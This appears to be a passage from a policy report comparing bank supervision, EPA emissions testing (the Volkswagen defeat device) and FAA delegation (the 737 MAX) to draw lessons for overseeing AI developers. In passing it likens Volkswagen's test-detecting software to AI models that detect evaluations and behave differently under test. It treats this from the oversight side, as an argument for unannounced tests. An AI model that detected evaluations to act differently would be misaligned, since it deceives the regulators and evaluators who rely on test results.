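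After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. In 2009 he reported that staff deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. One employee told him that regulatory capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job.

Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. Journalists published excerpts two years later. In them, her colleagues discuss how hard to press Goldman over a deal that one of them considered legal but shady. Segarra alleged that she was dismissed for refusing to soften her findings, which the New York Fed denied.

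Better statistical evidence comes from banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting. In a 2014 study, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. This suggests that closeness to local banks makes regulators more lenient. But the study does not isolate the effect of working inside a bank every day, and the evidence on resident examiners is mostly anecdotal.

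Examiners can also be lenient because they fear their own managers. Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reported in January 2026, citing several unnamed people, that supervisors had sidelined some examiners after banks complained to Bowman. Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank regulation at the Federal Reserve after the 2008 crisis, warned that examiners learn from such cases that being tough on banks damages their careers.

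The agencies have tried several remedies for capture. They rotate lead examiners every few years, and a 2004 law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they supervised. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve moved decisions about the largest banks to a committee with members from Washington and several regional offices. It also began comparing those banks with one another.

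These remedies have drawbacks. Rotation removes people just as they have learned how a complicated bank works, and committees decide slowly. In October 2026 Bowman complained that the Federal Reserve's committees had become "a source for plausible deniability" (The Standard, *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*).

### Fewer staff and narrower examinations

Bowman plans to replace the 12-district supervisory structure with five regions, each under one accountable leader. Examiners will stay in their current offices and keep supervising the same banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). Senior officials already receive monthly reports on unresolved concerns. Both changes address supervisors' slow decisions about Silicon Valley Bank.

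In October 2025 the Federal Reserve also planned to cut its supervision division in Washington from an authorised staff of nearly 500 to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Finance News Network's *Federal Reserve to Shrink Supervision Division*. This cut of about 30 per cent applies to the Washington division, while regional staff carry out most examinations. The Federal Reserve planned to reduce its total workforce by about 10 per cent as well.

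Bowman wants the remaining examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks. Starling Insights' *US Fed's Bowman Testifies on Supervisory and Regulatory Priorities* (2026) reports that she told Congress many outstanding demands to banks concerned procedures or paperwork. The Silicon Valley Bank case gives her some support, because a list of 31 findings can distract attention from the most important one. But the JPMorgan case shows a risk in her approach, because the bank's missing reports and poorly checked model would have looked like procedural faults until the losses appeared.

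### A right of entry for AI

JPMorgan cannot tell the OCC's examiners to leave, but Anthropic can end METR's access to its offices and systems. Evaluators with a legal right of entry would also not need to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. The European Commission can already demand documents and test models, but it does not station examiners inside AI developers.

Banks accept examination partly because they need a charter and deposit insurance. AI developers need neither, so a government would have to create a licence or require examination directly by law. It would also need examiners who could interpret their findings and managers willing to act on them.

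Examiners of AI companies would find it harder to check risk estimates than bank examiners do. Anthropic decides whether its own models have reached the thresholds in its safety policy, much as a bank estimates the risk that its own borrowers will default. Behn and colleagues could compare the banks' estimates with thousands of actual defaults, but no similar record exists for AI catastrophes. Examiners could use a company's logs to check its predictions about more frequent events, such as how often a safeguard fails. They could also ask several developers to assess the same open-weight model to see whose methods gave the most lenient results.

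Bank supervision also suggests a way to pay for such work. The OCC covers its costs with fees from the banks it supervises, and it does not have to follow the general federal pay scale. A similar fee on frontier developers could support far more staff than CAISI's $10 million a year. Such a system would need to prevent developers from choosing their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished that office.

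## Testing private products: the vehicle emissions laboratory and aircraft certification

Bank examiners work mainly from records that the bank produces, but a regulator of machines can also test the machines. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests cars at its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft, leaves much of the checking to the manufacturers' employees. The EPA approved Volkswagen's diesel cars and the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX without knowing of serious problems that the manufacturers knew about.

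### How Ann Arbor checks a car

A company may not sell a new car in the United States without a certificate of conformity, which confirms that the design meets pollution limits. Each certificate covers a test group of models with similar engines and emission controls. Blubaugh (2021), in *EPA vehicle and engine compliance*, counts about 600 certificates for 36 makers of cars and light trucks. Makers must renew their certificates every year, and the EPA can refuse each time.

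The manufacturer does most of the testing. It runs a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that imitates the resistance of a road, and collects the exhaust. The five standard test cycles include ones for aggressive driving, hot weather and cold weather. The main cycle lasts 1,874 seconds, and published rules prescribe the car's speed throughout.

The EPA reviews the results and repeats 10 to 15 per cent of the tests, according to its *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*. If the same share applies to certificates, the laboratory checks 60 to 90 of the 600. *US*, an online guide to American vehicle enforcement, reports that the agency at one time picked about two thirds of the tests to repeat at random and the rest because of a particular concern. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confirmatory certification testing*, the agency can demand any of the maker's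 test vehicles, or run the test at the maker's plant with equipment the maker must provide.

After the sale, manufacturers still have to test customers' cars at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles and report the results. The EPA also tests some used cars itself.

The laboratory's staff also develop emission controls and write test methods. EPA's *About the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory* credits the laboratory with more than 60 patents. Like the nuclear weapons laboratories, it therefore employs people who have tried to build the kind of technology they evaluate. Blubaugh, an EPA official, says one of the agency's principles is to meet manufacturers with "an equally capable technical team."

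Even an independent test can depend on the maker's information. To set the rollers correctly, the laboratory needs to know how much force air and tyres exert on the car at a steady speed. If the maker understates this force, the car appears cleaner and more economical than it is. After new rules in 2012, the EPA audited these figures and found violations that led to a $100 million civil penalty, according to its Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018).

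### A rule that relied on honesty

Cars can legitimately adjust their emission controls to suit conditions, for example by briefly reducing them to protect the engine from damage. The EPA allows such adjustments if the maker discloses them and they fit one of four exceptions. An adjustment that weakens the controls in normal driving and fits none of the exceptions is an illegal "defeat device".

The agency had known about defeat devices for decades. It took action against Chrysler, Toyota and General Motors in 1973, and in 1974 against Volkswagen, which had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. In the 1990s it found several makers of heavy-duty engines illegally using electronic controls (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2019). The settlement with the engine makers funded engineers at West Virginia University to develop equipment that could measure a truck's exhaust on the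 road.

The EPA responded to the early cases by adding test cycles and asking for fuller disclosure. But a company that intended to cheat could study the new cycles as easily as the old one and leave the device out of its application.

### How Volkswagen passed

Volkswagen wanted to sell economical, powerful and clean diesel cars in the United States. Its engineers could not meet the American limit on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, without compromises they thought customers would dislike, so they wrote software that detected the official test, much as some AI models detect an evaluation.

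According to the EPA's formal notice to Volkswagen, the software monitored signals including speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves when a car is tested on rollers. If the signals matched the official test, the software fully activated the emission controls. Otherwise it switched to a setting that released far more nitrogen oxides.

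Volkswagen sold such cars from model year 2009 to 2015. If the EPA chose a tenth of test groups at random each year, a group that was eligible in all seven years had about a 52 per cent chance of at least one random test (1 − 0.9⁷). The car would have passed every time, and testing all the groups would not have helped as long as the laboratory used the same cycles.

### Three cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research organisation, commissioned the research that exposed Volkswagen. It knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in tests, but expected American models to do better under the stricter American limits. It hoped to show European regulators that clean diesels were possible, and was not looking for fraud. It paid the West Virginia engineers well under $100,000 for the work.

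The team tested a 2012 Volkswagen Jetta, a 2013 Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They put a portable analyser in the back of each car, connected it to the exhaust pipe and drove on motorways, in city traffic and in the hills around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove the Passat to Seattle and back.

The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally met the limit except on hilly rural roads, so it is unlikely that the portable equipment or the driving caused the Volkswagens' high readings. Both Volkswagens passed the standard cycles on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator.

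The study tested only three cars, and its published report of May 2014 did not name the makers or allege a defeat device. Faults in two individual cars could have produced the same figures. The study gave regulators a reason to investigate, but they needed their own laboratories to rule out innocent explanations.

### From a discrepancy to an admission

When CARB and the EPA asked about the results, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled almost 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem. When it pleaded guilty in 2017, Volkswagen admitted that the recall had also made the software better at recognising from the steering wheel when a car was being tested.

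CARB tested the recalled cars in May 2015 and found that they still polluted too much on the road. Its engineers then changed the roller test to repeat one part of the standard cycle. The Passat's nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the test continued, though they should have stayed low if the car's controls were working properly.

In July CARB shared its results with the EPA and Volkswagen. The two regulators told the company that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the emissions. Volkswagen admitted the defeat device on 3 September 2015, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September, alleging that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In November it made a similar allegation about cars with larger engines, which it said emitted up to nine times the limit. By January 2017 the federal case had led to charges against six executives and employees and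 $4.3 billion in penalties.

The study, the laboratory work and the power to refuse a certificate all contributed to this outcome. Volkswagen had been able to dispute the road measurements for more than a year, but this became much harder once CARB could reproduce the fault on rollers and the company stood to lose a year's diesel sales.

### Why Ann Arbor missed it

The EPA gave its inspector general three reasons why it had not found the fraud itself. Light diesel cars were a very small part of the market, Volkswagen had hidden the software, and the laboratory relied entirely on the standard test cycles when it checked a manufacturer's results. Outside experts interviewed by the inspector general agreed that there had been no clear warning sign. The audit concentrated, however, on the controls in place after the scandal.

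That defence is only partly convincing. Roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the West Virginia study, but nobody noticed until analysts re-examined the data after it. CCJ's *EPA could have caught Volkswagen early on* also reports that Christopher Grundler, who ran the agency's transport office, later acknowledged that the road cycles it used to test heavy vehicles would have caught the software. The agency had concentrated those tests on trucks, which was a reasonable use of limited money because trucks produced far more diesel pollution.

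### Testing after 2015

A week after the announcement, the EPA expanded its testing (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*). The laboratory now supplements the standard cycles with variations on them, new cycles and on-road tests with portable analysers. It warns manufacturers that it may run such tests but does not disclose their design. Because manufacturers cannot prepare software for a test they have not seen, the software must keep the emissions controls working nearly all the time to pass.

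Using these "special tests," the EPA soon found another case. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an undisclosed device in about 104,000 Jeep and Ram diesels.

In 2018 the inspector general judged the new methods effective but found no written procedures for them, and worried that the agency might drop them if money ran short. Special testing, more applications and more cars on the road had all added to the laboratory's work, while the compliance staff had stayed about the same size.

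Money is still a concern. EPA (2026) requested $104 million for vehicle and fuel standards and certification in the 2027 financial year, about 5 per cent less than in 2026. The request is more than ten times CAISI's budget, though it also covers writing the standards. In December 2025 a union official at Ann Arbor said that several experts had left because of federal cuts and that their departures had created gaps in what the laboratory could do, according to WEMU's *AFGE union workers at Ann Arbor's EPA lab face continuing challenges* (2025).

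The laboratory's job is changing too. In February 2026 the EPA abolished its limits on vehicles' greenhouse gases and the associated testing, but kept its limits on nitrogen oxides and other conventional pollutants, as Mondaq's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* explains. In May, the agency proposed delaying stricter pollution limits for some vehicles until model year 2029 and changing some certification tests (EPA, 2026). The laboratory tests whether cars meet rules that politicians and officials set.

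### Why the FAA delegates

An airliner is harder to certify than a car. Its maker has to prove that thousands of details meet the rules, from the strength of the wings to how the software behaves after a sensor fails. The FAA's own engineers and test pilots examine part of this evidence. The agency authorises company employees to examine the rest on its behalf, a practice Congress has allowed since 1950.

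Boeing pays these employees, but when they approve a test or a calculation, they are supposed to apply the FAA's judgement. Until 2009 the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers, who dealt with the agency directly. It then moved Boeing to Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the company chose the engineers and they reported to its managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 employees worked in Boeing's ODA unit, and a little over 40 people in the FAA office responsible for Boeing supervised them.

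The main argument for delegation is that the FAA could not employ specialists in every subject. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Many of those specialists would have little to do between new aircraft projects and would lose touch with current design. Boeing's engineers work on such problems every day, and delegating to them lets the FAA reserve its own staff for whatever is new or most dangerous.

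Flying also became very safe under this system. U.S. airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed everyone on board a passenger flight. This record makes it hard to argue that delegation usually fails, but it does not prove that delegation works, because better training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed.

Like the FAA, the EPA leaves most testing to the manufacturer. The main difference is that the EPA has a laboratory that routinely repeats some of the tests.

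### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the system could push the nose down repeatedly in level flight.

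It did so on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Two investigations describe who knew what beforehand. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The Democratic majority's staff on the House Transportation Committee wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), drawing on internal company documents.

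| Date | What Boeing knew | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS command and judged the result catastrophic | Boeing did not report the result |
| 2013 | Staff expected more certification work and pilot training if they presented MCAS as a new function | Boeing planned to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system |
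| March 2016 | Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser more than four times as far | Some engineers and test pilots knew of the change, but the group that set pilot training did not |
| August 2017 | A warning that the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | The agency learned of this after the first crash |

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. Most pilots first heard of the system after the Lion Air crash.

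Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the next year, after his lawyers argued that the company's engineers had not told him about the change either. If so, the information did not reach even the Boeing employee whose job was to explain the aircraft to the regulator.

### Delegated engineers and overruled ones

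Boeing's authorised engineers did not close these gaps. According to the House committee, several of them knew about the ten-second result and none reported it to the FAA. Boeing's safety assessment assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised engineers who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

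The Joint Authorities panel found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. The panel believed that FAA specialists would probably have demanded a closer review if they had understood how the system used the stabiliser. But the agency had delegated much of the work and was not involved enough to make an independent assessment.

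The House committee also describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts, a problem that more staff would not have corrected. In one case, specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but managers accepted Boeing's argument that the change was impractical.

The FAA's worst error came after the Lion Air crash, when it knew about MCAS. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already reminded pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The Ethiopian crash followed three months later. This resembles the failure at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors identified the danger but did not act quickly enough.

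### The 2020 law and delegation today

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it in such a unit, and assign advisers to stay in contact with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Companies and supervisors who interfere with the authorised employees face fines. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilot behaviour before delegating the most critical decisions.

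Supporters of delegation had already made their case to Congress. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and needed to be improved, not replaced.

The law did not remove the conflict of interest. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit offered less opportunity for retaliation, but that managers could still use pay and layoff rankings against employees who acted for the FAA. The panel had finished most of its work before January 2024, when the cover over an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX because workers had not refitted its bolts.

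The FAA nevertheless continues to delegate, and in May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. Four months later it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency's own inspectors. The FAA had taken over that work for the MAX in 2019. The arrangement is something like Ann Arbor's spot checks, since inspectors can compare their findings with those of Boeing's employees, but it covers individual new aircraft and not the design.

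### What an independent test could have found

The EPA's Ann Arbor laboratory did not prevent the Volkswagen fraud, but the agency could expand its testing about three weeks after the company's admission because it already had the rollers, analysers and engineers. The FAA had no comparable way to repeat Boeing's work on MCAS, and the revised aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing and several authorities re-examined it.

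An independent simulator test might have exposed the problem with MCAS before the crashes. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted nose-down movement without simulating the sensor failure that caused it in the accidents. That failure also set off several other alarms, which confused the crews. A public laboratory could have simulated the whole failure with ordinary airline pilots, but only if it knew that MCAS depended on one sensor. The Volkswagen case shows how easily a laboratory can miss a feature that the manufacturer does not disclose.

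Outside researchers are useful here because they choose their own questions. The West Virginia team wanted to know how much diesels polluted on the road, which the official test did not measure. They could find out cheaply because anyone can rent a car, attach an analyser and drive it without the manufacturer's permission. Nobody could have done the same with a 737 MAX, because universities usually cannot afford an airliner, few people had access to a MAX simulator, and independent pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

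Released AI models resemble the cars in that a researcher can buy access and ask questions that no official test includes. But most closed models run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can see the queries, change the model between two tests or close the account. Volkswagen, by contrast, could not tell that researchers were driving one of its cars to Seattle with an emissions analyser in the back. Open-weight models do not have this disadvantage, and laws that protect good-faith researchers from losing their accounts would reduce it for closed models. Unreleased models are more like the 737 MAX, because outsiders depend on the company even to learn that a feature exists.

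An AI regulator could also copy Ann Arbor's unannounced tests. The tests worked on cars because driving is easy to vary and the laboratory could check the results against real roads. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's behaviour in tests with a sample of its behaviour in ordinary use. That would require access to the developer's records and safeguards for users' privacy. The regulator would also need something like the certificate of conformity, since Volkswagen disputed the measurements until it risked losing its American diesel sales.

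Delegation could give such a regulator access to specialists it could not hire. The law might require a developer's safety researchers to report certain findings directly to the state, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. Boeing's experience suggests that the law would also have to stop managers from using pay or promotion to discourage reports.
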